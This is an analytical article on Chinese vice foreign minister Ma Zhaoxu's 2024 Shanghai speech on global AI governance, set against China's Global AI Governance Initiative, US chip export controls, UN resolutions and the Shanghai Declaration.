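# Ma Zhaoxu's speech at the 2024 High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance in Shanghai

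## China's AI diplomacy before the speech, October 2023 to July 2024

In July 2024 Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, spoke on the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which was also called the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance that year. He restated the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that President Xi Jinping had put forward nine months earlier. The speech is a brief official account of what China wants from AI diplomacy: equal rights to the technology for all states, a larger say for developing countries, and an end to monopolies and exclusive blocs.

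### Ma Zhaoxu

Ma has a doctorate in political economics, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's profile *Ma Zhaoxu* (2019), but he has made his career in diplomacy, much of it at the United Nations. He ran the ministry's Information Department from 2009 to 2011, served as an assistant minister until 2013 and then became ambassador to Australia, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of China Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2016), published when he arrived in Geneva as China's permanent representative. In 2018 he moved to New York as China's permanent representative to the UN, and in July 2019 he returned to Beijing as a vice foreign minister. He was responsible for international organisations and conferences, international economic affairs and arms control, Wang reported in *Veteran diplomat appointed vice-foreign minister* (2019). In January 2023 he became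 the ministry's third-ranking official, with a full minister's rank and charge of its daily business, according to the South China Morning Post.

AI does not appear in that 2019 list of duties, but Ma's responsibility for it can be inferred fairly safely from the way the ministry divides its work. Sun Xiaobo, director-general of the ministry's Department of Arms Control, spoke for the ministry when the organisers presented the 2024 Shanghai conference to the press, and arms control was in Ma's portfolio. Ma himself had also met Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, in August 2023, before the Initiative existed. "AI security governance" was on their agenda, according to the ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with UN Under-Secretary-General* (2023), but the ministry did not publish what he said about it.

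### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 in a keynote speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's overseas investment and infrastructure programme. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the foreign ministry linked it to three earlier Chinese initiatives, on development, security and civilisation. The ministry published the full English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), two days later. Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, asked the UN secretary-general to circulate the Initiative to the General Assembly under five agenda items, including sustainable development, biological weapons and cybercrime.

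The text has three introductory paragraphs and eleven unnumbered clauses. In the introduction, China asks for "equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so "security" here may cover more than military and intelligence matters. The first clause, on people-centred AI, has the same ambiguity. Its aim is human wellbeing, "on the premise of ensuring social security", which here means public safety, not welfare payments. In the same clause, China supports using AI to address climate change and biodiversity loss.

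On sovereignty, China says that anyone who supplies AI products or services abroad should obey the receiving country's laws. Taken literally, this would require a foreign chatbot company to follow local censorship rules as well as privacy rules. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in another state's internal affairs or "social systems".

Under the heading of AI for good, China asks states to respect international law and to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. It also asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent with military AI. The text does not propose a ban or a treaty.

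The clause on equal rights is the most politically confrontational. China wants every state to have the same right to build and use AI, whatever its "size, strength, or social system". It calls for shared knowledge and open-source release, and it opposes drawing ideological lines, forming exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development, and creating barriers that disrupt the AI supply chain "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

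China proposes a system for testing and assessing AI by risk level, with different rules for different tiers and categories. The text does not specify the levels or who would do the testing. It also says that developers should make their systems more explainable and predictable, and that AI should always remain under human control. Three shorter clauses cover privacy and data protection, bias in data and algorithms, and ethical review. These are mostly measures a government would take at home.

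In the remaining clauses, China calls for wide participation and decisions by consensus, "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". In practice, consensus would let any participant hold up a common rule. China also encourages the use of AI to guard against AI risks. In the last clause, it asks for more "representation and voice" for developing countries, and for assistance to close the gap between them and the countries that already have the technology. It also makes the document's only institutional proposal, a cautious one in which it supports *discussions* within the UN on establishing an international institution to govern AI.

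The Initiative is non-binding and has no budget or timetable. Western governments would have few objections to much of it, including the provisions on human control, privacy and fairness. Its clauses on technological barriers and developing countries set it apart, and they came out of a dispute that was already a year old.

### Export controls and the "small yard, high fence"

The Initiative names no country, but it was obviously aimed at Washington. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department had restricted China's purchases of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. According to a legal summary, *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, the rule cut off China's direct access to the most advanced US chips, design software and manufacturing equipment, as well as its indirect access through foreign manufacturers. The rule reached much further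 than American exports because every high-end chip in the world has some connection to US technology, and China had no domestic substitutes of equal quality.

On 17 October 2023, the day before Xi's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced tighter chip export controls in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). It added a "performance density" threshold to stop chip designers from working around the existing performance limit. It also required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and put 13 Chinese entities on its trade blacklist. The timing is weak evidence that the Initiative was a response to these rules, because Chinese officials had probably drafted it well before and already had a grievance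 over the 2022 rules.

The Bureau justified the controls on military grounds, arguing that advanced AI, built on advanced chips, can improve the speed and accuracy of military planning and decisions. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, had given the policy its slogan in April 2023, when he said at the Brookings Institution that the United States would protect its key technologies with "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow range of goods. He rejected the Chinese description of this as a "technology blockade" and said the measures did not target emerging economies, according to the transcript at The American Presidency Project.

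China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said at a press conference on 7 March 2024 that attempts to build a "small yard, high fence" in AI would be mistakes "with historic consequences", according to the ministry's *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024). Caixin's *Foreign Minister Says Beijing Ready to Work With Other Countries on AI* (2024) made explicit the reference to Washington that Wang had only implied. Wang summarised the Initiative as three aims: AI as a force for good, safety and fairness. He also announced that China would bring a resolution to the General Assembly on AI capacity building, which means helping poorer countries develop and use AI through training, infrastructure, data and funding.

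Wang argued that the "small yard, high fence" policy cannot stop other countries' technological progress, and that it will fragment supply chains and weaken humanity's ability to deal with AI risks. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the Initiative, which criticizes exclusive groups for obstructing development. The harder disagreement is over whether controls on AI can be narrow at all, because the same chips can train a model for a hospital or an army. American officials conclude that they must control the chips, while Chinese officials conclude that any such control restricts civilian development too. Chinese officials present this as a problem for every developing country, although the rules fall mainly on China.

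### Bletchley and the United Nations

While this dispute went on, China worked on two diplomatic tracks. One was through the AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two weeks after Xi's announcement. China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories were mainly concerned with "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop their own policies to address them. Sim, in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, noted that China and the United States had last signed an international agreement together in 2018, on Arctic fishing.

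China signed the Declaration while still promoting its own programme. Reuters reported that Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who represented China, told the summit that large and small countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", which is almost word for word from the Initiative. Little of China's programme made it into the Declaration. The signatories welcomed help for developing countries in a single sentence, proposed working through "existing international fora", and did not mention a UN institution for AI or trade barriers.

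China had more room to act in the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, but the United States acted first. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, the first UN resolution on the subject. It had 123 co-sponsors, according to Lederer (2024) in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*. China was one of them but joined only at the last minute, Bloomberg reported in *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024).

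On 1 July, the UN General Assembly adopted China's own resolution, 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), by consensus. Chinese officials said it had more than 140 co-sponsors, and the General Assembly's record of the draft lists 143. China and 27 other states put it forward in June, and another 115 joined later. The original 28 were all developing countries, including Indonesia, Egypt, Nigeria and Pakistan. The later group included the United States, Britain, Japan and most European Union members. India, Mexico and Argentina did not sponsor it.

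In the resolution the Assembly asks richer countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so", for several kinds of help:

- money and technical assistance, including transfers of technology "on mutually agreed terms";
- training courses, joint research laboratories and AI capacity-building centres;
- wider access to digital infrastructure and skills, since many countries lack the connections on which AI depends.

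The non-binding resolution also asks governments to consider open-source AI, including its risks and benefits, and to take account of many languages in the training data of large language models. The secretary-general was to report on developing countries' difficulties at the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025.

A comparison with the Initiative gives some idea of what China gave up to get so many signatures.

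| | Initiative, October 2023 | Resolution 78/311, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | Equal rights to develop and use it | Equal opportunities, with respect for intellectual property |
| Barriers | Opposition to exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | A "non-discriminatory business environment"; concern about actions contrary to international law |
| The UN | Discussions on an institution to govern AI | A central role in development cooperation; no new institution |
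| Human rights | No use of the term | Repeated references |
| Military AI | Prudence, especially from major countries | Outside the resolution's scope |

Chinese officials described the resolution in broader terms than its wording supports. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told reporters on 2 July that it supported the UN "in playing a central role", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 2, 2024* (2024). In the resolution, that role is in "international development cooperation", a task the UN has had for decades. On AI governance, the Assembly only backed developing countries' participation and representation in international forums.

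The phrase about a non-discriminatory business environment was vague enough for both China and the United States to accept. Beijing meant to use it to criticise US investment restrictions. On the day of the adoption, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, a former head of the arms control department, thanked the United States for its "positive role", then attacked a rule the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He told reporters that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment.

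Lederer took the two resolutions as a sign that the rivals were cooperating on first steps. Bloomberg called the Chinese one "largely symbolic" and saw a contest over who writes the rules. The evidence favours Bloomberg on substance. Each government could sponsor the other's text because neither had to change a policy. Still, Mao said that China was ready to act on the understandings Xi and President Joe Biden had reached in San Francisco, and to step up dialogue with Washington on AI.

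### The World AI Conference

The World AI Conference (WAIC) was China's third venue, and the only one it hosted. It is a yearly conference and trade fair in Shanghai that had taken place six times since 2018. Nine ministries and agencies organised the 2024 conference with the city, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024), and the organisers expected more than 500 exhibitors, including Tesla and Microsoft.

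The new High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance added a diplomatic forum to the fair. Government officials and heads of international organisations would set out their policies there, and a representative of China's science ministry would chair the meeting. Sun Xiaobo presented the plans in June and promised broad participation and consensus, terms also used in the Initiative. After the event, *2024 World AI Conference* (He, 2024), a commentary for the Communist Party's newspaper *People's Daily*, called it an important step towards putting the Initiative into practice.

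Premier Li Qiang opened the conference on 4 July, three days after the General Assembly adopted China's resolution (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China urges consensus on global AI governance*, 2024). The timing helped Ma and the other Chinese speakers, who could point their foreign guests to a recent UN consensus, at least on capacity building.

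## What Ma said in Shanghai in July 2024

Almost everything on record about Ma's speech comes from four sentences in *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024), which Xinhua, China's state news agency, filed from Shanghai on 6 July. Two paraphrase Ma and two quote him, for a total of 36 words in English. The foreign ministry appears to have published neither a text nor a summary, in Chinese or English. It did publish his video address to a training workshop that September, *Enhancing AI Capacity Building and Promoting Fair and Inclusive Global AI Governance* (2024), and his speech at the 2025 conference, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), so it does not routinely withhold his remarks on AI.

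### The forum and the ministerial roundtable

Ma spoke at the main forum on AI governance. The conference had 107 forums, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) gives the titles of the three main ones as "Global AI Governance", "Industrial Development" and "Scientific Frontiers". Concordia AI is a Beijing-based AI safety organisation that took part in the conference. Xinhua did not give the day of the speech, which must fall between the opening on 4 July and the dispatch two days later. Xinhua also quoted other speakers, including Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology, but placed only Ma at the governance forum.

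China also held a ministerial roundtable with more than 30 countries during the conference. Ministers there discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). The organisers' closing statement (Barchart, 2024) was vaguer. It said that participants had exchanged views on development, safety and governance, and wanted to build an "open, fair, and effective governance mechanism". That phrase also appears in the introduction to the Initiative's Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), so it may reflect the hosts' drafting more than what the foreign ministers said.

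The roundtable was probably a separate session from the forum where Ma spoke. Concordia AI lists the governance forum among the main forums and treats the ministerial meeting, first held in 2024, as a separate event, although it does not explicitly distinguish the two. Ma spoke at the 2025 ministerial meeting, alongside Yin and the mayor of Shanghai. He may well have spoken at the 2024 meeting too, but neither Concordia AI nor the organisers mentioned him in their accounts of it.

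### The remarks beside the Initiative

Most of what Xinhua reported has a close match in the Initiative.

| Ma's remarks, as Xinhua reported them | The Initiative | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Every nation has a right to develop and apply AI equitably, whatever its "size, power, wealth, or social structure" | Equal rights to develop and use AI, regardless of "size, strength, or social system" | Nearly verbatim, with wealth added |
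| More "representation and influence" for developing countries | More "representation and voice" for them | Nearly verbatim |
| Opposition to exclusionary alliances | Opposition to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries | Same point |
| Opposition to monopolising AI resources | Opposition to barriers created through technological monopolies | Broader |
| Opposition to dictating rules unilaterally | Wide participation and decisions by consensus | Sharper |
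| Condemnation of malicious interference in other countries' initiatives | Opposition to obstructing other countries' AI development | Similar, in harsher words |

Ma presumably spoke in Chinese, and Xinhua's English looks like a fresh translation of familiar phrases. For example, "social structure" is an odd translation of the Chinese term that the ministry renders as "social system". "Malicious" may also be a translator's choice, so it is poor evidence that Ma had hardened his tone. So may "inherent", which Xinhua put before "right". If Ma used an equivalent, he was describing a right that states have by nature, whether or not other states have agreed to it, and China does not go that far in the English text of the Initiative.

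Ma's remark about rules is the clearest change of substance. In the Initiative, China asks for equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules for all countries. Huanqiu's *中国为全球人工智能治理贡献智慧* (2024), a reprint of a *People's Daily* article published after the conference, quotes this passage. Ma turned the request into an accusation that someone was trying to write the rules alone. He also widened the complaint about monopolies. In the Initiative, China objects to the use of technological monopolies to create barriers and disrupt supply chains, whereas Ma objected to any attempt to monopolise "AI resources", a term that could include chips, data, computing power and skilled people.

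Much of the Initiative is missing from Xinhua's account of the speech, which does not report Ma mentioning open-source release, sanctions, military AI, risk-based testing or a UN institution.

### Whom Ma was criticising

Ma named no country in the reported remarks, but he almost certainly meant the United States and the allies that support its restrictions. His colleagues had been more direct that week. According to Fortune (2024), Fu Cong had warned that the proposed US investment limits would "divide the world in terms of the standards" and the rules for AI. Ma raised similar concerns when he complained about alliances and unilateral rules.

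Xinhua's coverage also suggests that Ma meant the United States. In *共同走向更加美好的智能未来*, a commentary on the conference, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote that China firmly opposed a "small yard, high fence" in AI and the use of technological monopoly and unilateral sanctions to hold back development. "Small yard, high fence" was Sullivan's slogan, so readers of Chinese news would have known which country was meant. In its report on Ma, Xinhua followed his criticism immediately with a comment from George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, who found it understandable that Washington wanted an advantage over Beijing. Putting the comment there makes little sense unless Xinhua understood Ma to be talking about Washington.

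Ma may have been criticizing more than one government. Xiao Qian, a deputy dean at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, objected in the *People's Daily* article that safety did not belong only to a "club" of developed countries. Ma's phrase "exclusionary alliances" would describe such a club as well as it describes export controls.

### Li Qiang and Yin Hejun

Premier Li Qiang had already made a gentler version of the case at the opening ceremony, before about 1,000 people. The ministry published a detailed summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024). Li made three proposals:

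- deeper cooperation on innovation, through joint research, cross-border data flows, "free trade in equipment" and stable supply chains;
- inclusive development, with help for developing countries and cheap AI services for small businesses and the public;
- coordinated governance, including an international mechanism open to every country and common standards to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable".

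Li's call for "free trade in equipment" was a politer version of Ma's complaint. It is incompatible with the US chip controls, but Li accused nobody. He was opening a trade fair and hoping for foreign exhibitors, so he had good reason to be courteous. Ma, as a diplomat at a governance forum, had more freedom to complain. The difference in tone may be exaggerated, because the ministry summarised Li's whole speech and Xinhua picked out a few lines of Ma's.

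Li also said more about what countries should do than Ma is known to have said. A year later, China reused Li's three headings, almost word for word, as the aims of the AI organisation it wanted to set up in Shanghai. At the 2024 opening ceremony, the UN Industrial Development Organization offered practical help by launching a Shanghai centre for AI in manufacturing. The centre was meant for developing countries, above all the poorest, according to Zhang's (2024) commentary *平衡发展与治理* in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*.

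Yin Hejun told the conference that, despite their differences over AI, countries agreed that it must be "always subject to human oversight" and that this would require cooperation among all nations. China says much the same in the Initiative. Ma, in his reported remarks, instead treated other governments' conduct as the obstacle to cooperation.

### Safety and loss of control

Xinhua's four sentences on Ma contain nothing about safety or loss of control, the risk that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system. Other speakers at the conference did discuss these subjects. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on safety and governance among the 107, up from 10 of 133 the year before, and held one itself on 5 July. There Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, listed loss of control and existential risk among his concerns and suggested spending 10% of AI research and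 development on safety, according to Concordia AI (2024). Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, warned at the same forum of a possible loss of control as systems approach what he called "SuperAI". He also told the conference that safety work received less than 1% of computing power, *Wenhui Bao* reported. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, quoted in Xinhua's commentary, went further and imagined a conflict between silicon-based and carbon-based life.

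Ma may also have spoken about risks and human control, although Xinhua quoted him on power and fairness. Its reporters had already quoted Zhou on risks and Yin on human oversight earlier in the article, so they had little need to quote a third official on these subjects. The Initiative Ma was restating includes human control among its principles. Li had also called human control of AI a red line at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, so Ma could have repeated the point without departing from policy.

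A detailed warning about loss of control would have been more surprising. Xi's first known reference to that risk for AI specifically came at the 2026 conference, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion published by a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. A vice foreign minister was unlikely to give such a warning two years before the president mentioned the risk. We can fairly say that Xinhua, writing for foreign readers, chose to present Ma's speech as one about access and influence.

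### Does an equal right to AI oblige others to share it?

Ma's claim that every state has an equal right to AI could imply weak or strong obligations for other states. On a modest reading, no state may forbid another to develop the technology. A stronger reading would also bar a government from blocking its rivals' purchases from willing sellers in other countries. The strongest would require countries with advanced chips and models to supply them to those without.

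The last of these does not follow from the right itself, just as a right to build a house does not oblige a neighbour to sell bricks. China has not claimed such a duty in its formal texts either. The Initiative *calls for* shared knowledge and open-source release, and China's General Assembly resolution provided for technology transfers "on mutually agreed terms", which lets a supplier refuse.

The American reply is that some of these goods are dangerous in a rival's hands. Arab News' *China says US targeting of AI not helpful to healthy development* described the Treasury's draft rules as aimed at investments that could threaten US national security, and the Commerce Department had justified the chip controls by citing military planning. If those fears are sound, a duty to share would require a government to strengthen a rival's armed forces. Hardly any government, including China's, would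 accept that. The investment rules are the easiest to defend because they bind American investors, and a Chinese start-up has no right to their money.

The chip controls are harder to defend because they also bind manufacturers outside the United States. When Washington stops a company in a third country from selling to a Chinese buyer, it is interfering in a sale between two other parties, not just declining to share its own technology. Ma's complaint is strongest here. American officials can answer that the chips depend on US technology, whose owner may set conditions on its use. That answer is reasonable when the American contribution is large but weakens as the contribution shrinks, and Washington has an obvious interest in setting a low threshold for how much is enough.

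Chinese critics do not usually deny that security can justify limits, but they say that Washington stretches the idea too far. Yao Xu of Fudan University made that complaint about "some countries" in the *People's Daily* article. Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that Xi was still objecting to the "overstretching" of national security in July 2026. China also treats AI as a security matter at home. Less than two weeks after the conference, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for AI safety oversight and grouped the subject with national security and public safety. Developers of public chatbots in China must also give regulators access to their models and win approval before release. Beijing therefore accepts that a state may restrict AI for its own protection. It disagrees with Washington about how real the threat is and how far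 the restrictions should reach, and an appeal to equal rights cannot settle either point.

The same argument now extends to AI models. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed restricting access to American models. The owner of a model gives up much less by sharing it than the owner of a chip does, because a model can be copied and the original kept, so refusing to share looks less generous. But the owner can't take back a copy after handing it over, which strengthens the security case for caution.

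Export controls are not the main obstacle for most developing countries. Dilma Rousseff, president of the New Development Bank, and the other senior international officials in Shanghai spoke of unequal resources and the danger that poorer countries would fall further behind. A country without enough computing power, trained engineers or reliable networks needs practical help and gains little from a promise that nobody will interfere with its AI industry. In the remarks Xinhua reported, Ma asked for these countries to have more influence but offered them no equipment, money or training.

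## The Shanghai Declaration and the foreign response in 2024

The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance was the fullest statement of China's position to come out of the conference. Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, announced it at the opening ceremony on 4 July. It is about 1,000 words long in English and, unlike Ma's speech, has a published text. Foreign commentators took more interest in it than in Ma's speech.

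### Who issued the Declaration

The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) does not identify who agreed to it, although its wording suggests an agreement between governments. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's English version repeatedly uses "we agree", and "we decide" once, without defining "we". It lists no signatories, whereas the British government named every country behind the Bletchley Declaration. It also ends by looking forward to "positive responses from governments", which suggests that governments had not already agreed to the text.

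Reports from the time disagree about who issued the Shanghai Declaration. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs attributed it to the conference. China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) attributed it to the city, as did the headline of TechNode's *Shanghai authorities call for reviewable and trustworthy AI tech* (2024). In *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI*, written for a Shanghai news site, Zhu (2024) said it represented "China's stance". Another China Daily report, republished by the Shanghai Municipal Government, describes the event as "adopting" the Declaration but mentions no vote or signing. Nothing suggests that the 30-odd countries at the ministerial roundtable signed it either.

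The Declaration is best understood as a statement of Chinese policy issued in the conference's name. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists it with the Initiative under "Positions" on *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, a web page of its arms control department. *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025), a brief from the National University of Singapore, likewise treats the two documents as texts that China launched through "its own platforms".

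### The five parts

Development comes first in the Shanghai Declaration and takes up seven of the nineteen paragraphs in its numbered parts, more than any other topic. The declaration calls for more AI research in fields such as healthcare, farming and transport, more training for AI professionals, and faster use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and mining. It promises to "closely watch and mitigate" the effect on jobs. It also supports a free and orderly flow of data "in accordance with the law", which lets any government keep data at home if its laws require it. It opposes "discriminatory and exclusive data training", an unclear phrase that could refer to biased training data or to data that some companies or countries keep to themselves.

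The most political paragraphs are at the end of this part. One calls for equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules for all countries. The next repeats the Initiative's demand that AI suppliers obey the laws of the receiving country, and adds that they should respect its religious and cultural traditions and values.

The part on safety has the most concrete commitments:

- reliable AI technologies that people can review, monitor and trace;
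- national systems for testing AI by risk level and for ethical review of scientific work;
- human decision-making and supervision over the AI tools that countries use to prevent AI risks;
- stronger cybersecurity, and joint action against disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion;
- cooperation to keep AI out of the hands of terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups, and to stop the theft of personal data.

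The Shanghai Declaration only encourages countries to set up testing and ethical review, and only "in light of their national conditions". Its wording on disinformation and crime is firmer, but it has no signatories and so binds nobody. Like the Initiative, it does not define its risk levels.

The Shanghai Declaration calls for a governance mechanism "of a global scope", with the United Nations as "the main channel". This goes well beyond the resolution that China had steered through the General Assembly three days earlier, which gave the UN a central role in development cooperation. The contrast suggests what Chinese officials want when they do not have to negotiate the wording. The declaration also proposes that regulators and professional bodies share their methods for testing and certifying AI, and it welcomes a role for companies, research institutes and individuals.

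The last two parts of the Shanghai Declaration, on public participation and social well-being, are short. The first calls for consultations and surveys "to include the public in decision-making on AI", along with education about the technology and its dangers. The second lists healthcare, education, care of the elderly and sustainable development. The declaration names no body to carry out any of this and sets no deadline.

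### Ma's themes and the treatment of safety

Ma's speech and the Shanghai Declaration agree most closely on equal rights and a larger voice for developing countries. They differ in how they treat the United States. Ma attacked monopolies, exclusionary alliances and unilateral rule-making, while the Shanghai Declaration only asks countries to "avoid technical barriers". It omits the Initiative's passage on exclusive groups and technological monopolies, which the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called a "thinly veiled broadside at the United States".

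Unlike Ma, Chen was asking others to endorse a text, which is most likely why he did not attack Washington. China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) quotes him appealing to governments, scientists and industry for "positive responses", and an attack would have made it harder for many of them to respond.

The Shanghai Declaration goes further than Ma is known to have gone by promising to "promote fair distribution of AI infrastructure", which presumably includes data centres and computing power. This comes closer than anything in the Initiative to asking richer countries to share their hardware. But it does not oblige them to share anything, and the only means it mentions are unspecified "cooperation platforms".

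The declaration's section on safety is its main addition to Ma's reported remarks, but it is narrower than its title suggests. Three of its five paragraphs are mostly about personal data, hacking, disinformation and crime, which English speakers would usually call security. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, can even cover the control of politically sensitive content.

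The Shanghai Declaration does not mention frontier models, catastrophic harm or loss of control. It also weakens the Initiative's principle of human control. It lists "controllability" as a general aim in the introduction, but mentions human supervision only for the AI tools that countries use against AI risks. Chinese scientists at the same conference were much blunter. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, said that poor governance could make AI lethal, according to Zhu.

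### Coverage abroad

Ma's speech drew almost no separate notice outside China. News agencies focused on Premier Li Qiang instead. AFP's *Chinese premier calls for international AI cooperation* (2024) reported Li's appeal for a more open mindset in the context of a growing rivalry with Washington, which had revoked some chip export licences that April. TRT World's *China calls for international AI cooperation* (2024), from Turkey's public broadcaster, ran much the same text. Anadolu Agency's *Chinese Premier warns* (2024) led with Li's warning that no country could escape AI's risks. The summary at the top of Akin Gump's *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024), a note from an American law firm, is also about Li's proposals.

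This is not surprising, since a premier outranks a vice minister and Ma was repeating an established position. The Lowy Institute's remark about a "broadside" concerns the Initiative, though it would apply just as well to what Ma said.

The Lowy Institute also accused the Chinese government of using AI to produce disinformation and sway opinion, including in Taiwan's election in January 2024. If that is right, the pledge against manipulating public opinion is the least credible in the Declaration. Foreign governments would also find it hard to enforce, since a state that runs such a campaign can usually deny it.

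Some popular coverage was confused. *World AI Conference* (2024), in the technology magazine New Atlas, had a headline saying that the United States and China agreed that humanity must come first, but the only agreement in the article was the UN resolution, which the United States had co-sponsored. The article also called the Declaration the first governance guidelines for AI, although the OECD and UNESCO had published principles years before.

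American and European co-sponsorship of that milder text is also weak evidence of what Western governments thought of the Declaration. They could have supported the milder text and still rejected the UN as the main channel for governing AI, or a commitment to distribute infrastructure fairly.

### The foreign voices Xinhua chose

Xinhua reported that conference guests from around the world had "widely endorsed" China's proposal. In support, it quoted Sassine Ghazi, chief executive of the American company Synopsys, as saying that the best way to balance innovation and responsibility was to "work together globally". Ghazi's remark hardly endorses anything specific. Synopsys also sells chip-design software, which US export rules restrict, so he had a commercial reason to praise cooperation in Shanghai.

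The two foreigners whom Xinhua quoted alongside Ma did not comment on his speech either. George Chen of the Asia Group was worried about military AI. He called Washington's wish for an advantage understandable, and he asked for a global consensus to "prevent AI from being weaponized", warning that the consequences of failing could be "unthinkable". Jose Roberto, Brazil's deputy consul-general in Shanghai, saw a gap between the Global South and developed countries. He said that his side was arranging visits to AI institutions in Shanghai and Beijing and that he was "very excited for the collaboration".

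Roberto's comment is the more useful of the two because it suggests that a developing country hoped to gain access to China's laboratories and companies. But he was a consular official, and he did not say that Brazil supported the Declaration. State media chose both men, and a critic of China's position was unlikely to appear in the article. The same caveat applies to Federica Marconi of Italy's Institute of International Affairs, whom Yu and colleagues quoted in Xinhua's commentary on the benefits of consistent international standards.

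Yao Xu of Fudan University told the *People's Daily*, in the article that Huanqiu reprinted, that the Declaration had received a positive response from all quarters. He said this within days of Chen's appeal for such responses, and did not name any government there that had responded positively.

### Roberts and Cai on China's aims

Huw Roberts, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute and an associate fellow of the British defence think tank RUSI, published the most substantial outside assessment in September on the policy website East Asia Forum. *China's ambitions for global AI governance* (Roberts, 2024) found that the Declaration had little detail and, in isolation, "little significance". Roberts thought the Declaration mattered as part of a wider effort, including the Initiative and the UN resolution, through which China was promoting a UN-centred system and presenting itself as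 the champion of the Global South.

Many commentators saw this effort as a sign of China's strength. Roberts agreed in part, since China is a leading developer, exporter and regulator of AI, but he saw the effort mainly as a reaction to weakness. Western states had started most of the existing sets of international principles, sometimes intending to exclude China. In late 2022, ChatGPT surprised Chinese policymakers and made them worry about political stability at home. It also made AI governance a priority for world leaders when China had little influence over the discussion.

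The timing of the Initiative, just before the Bletchley summit, supports him. His examples of exclusion are UNESCO, the OECD and the G7, but China is a member of UNESCO. Strength and weakness are also compatible explanations, because a large AI industry gives a government the means to start its own forum, and having few seats where others write the rules gives it a motive.

Roberts also argued that China's actions did not match its language about inclusion. He said China had concentrated on partnerships against Western dominance, through the BRICS group of large emerging economies and the G77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN. China had also refused to sign an agreement at the AI summit in Seoul that May, which he thought could show reluctance to join efforts that neither China nor the UN leads. Such reluctance would weaken Ma's complaint about exclusive alliances, but the evidence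 for it is mixed. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the industry safety commitments at Seoul.

He also doubted that the UN could do what China wanted of it. He accepted that it had legitimacy, because every country belongs to it, but thought it too gridlocked to handle many of the problems of a technical, general-purpose technology. He and the Chinese drafters disagreed about the purpose of governance. The UN suits a programme meant mainly to give every state a fair say, but a smaller body with technical staff would be better at testing new models within weeks of their release. Such a body would leave out most developing countries.

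Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies, answered many of the same questions on the same website a few days later. In *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, Cai (2024) described the Declaration as an extension of the Initiative and credited it with "concrete strategies" for cooperation. Roberts is closer to the text on this point. Cai also wrote that documents such as the Initiative provide specific technical standards, which is hard to reconcile with the undefined risk levels.

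Cai found China's position largely consistent with the Bletchley Declaration, with an added emphasis on each country's own path of development and on opposition to ideological divisions. This assessment is fair on international cooperation but less convincing on safety, given the Bletchley signatories' focus on catastrophic harm.

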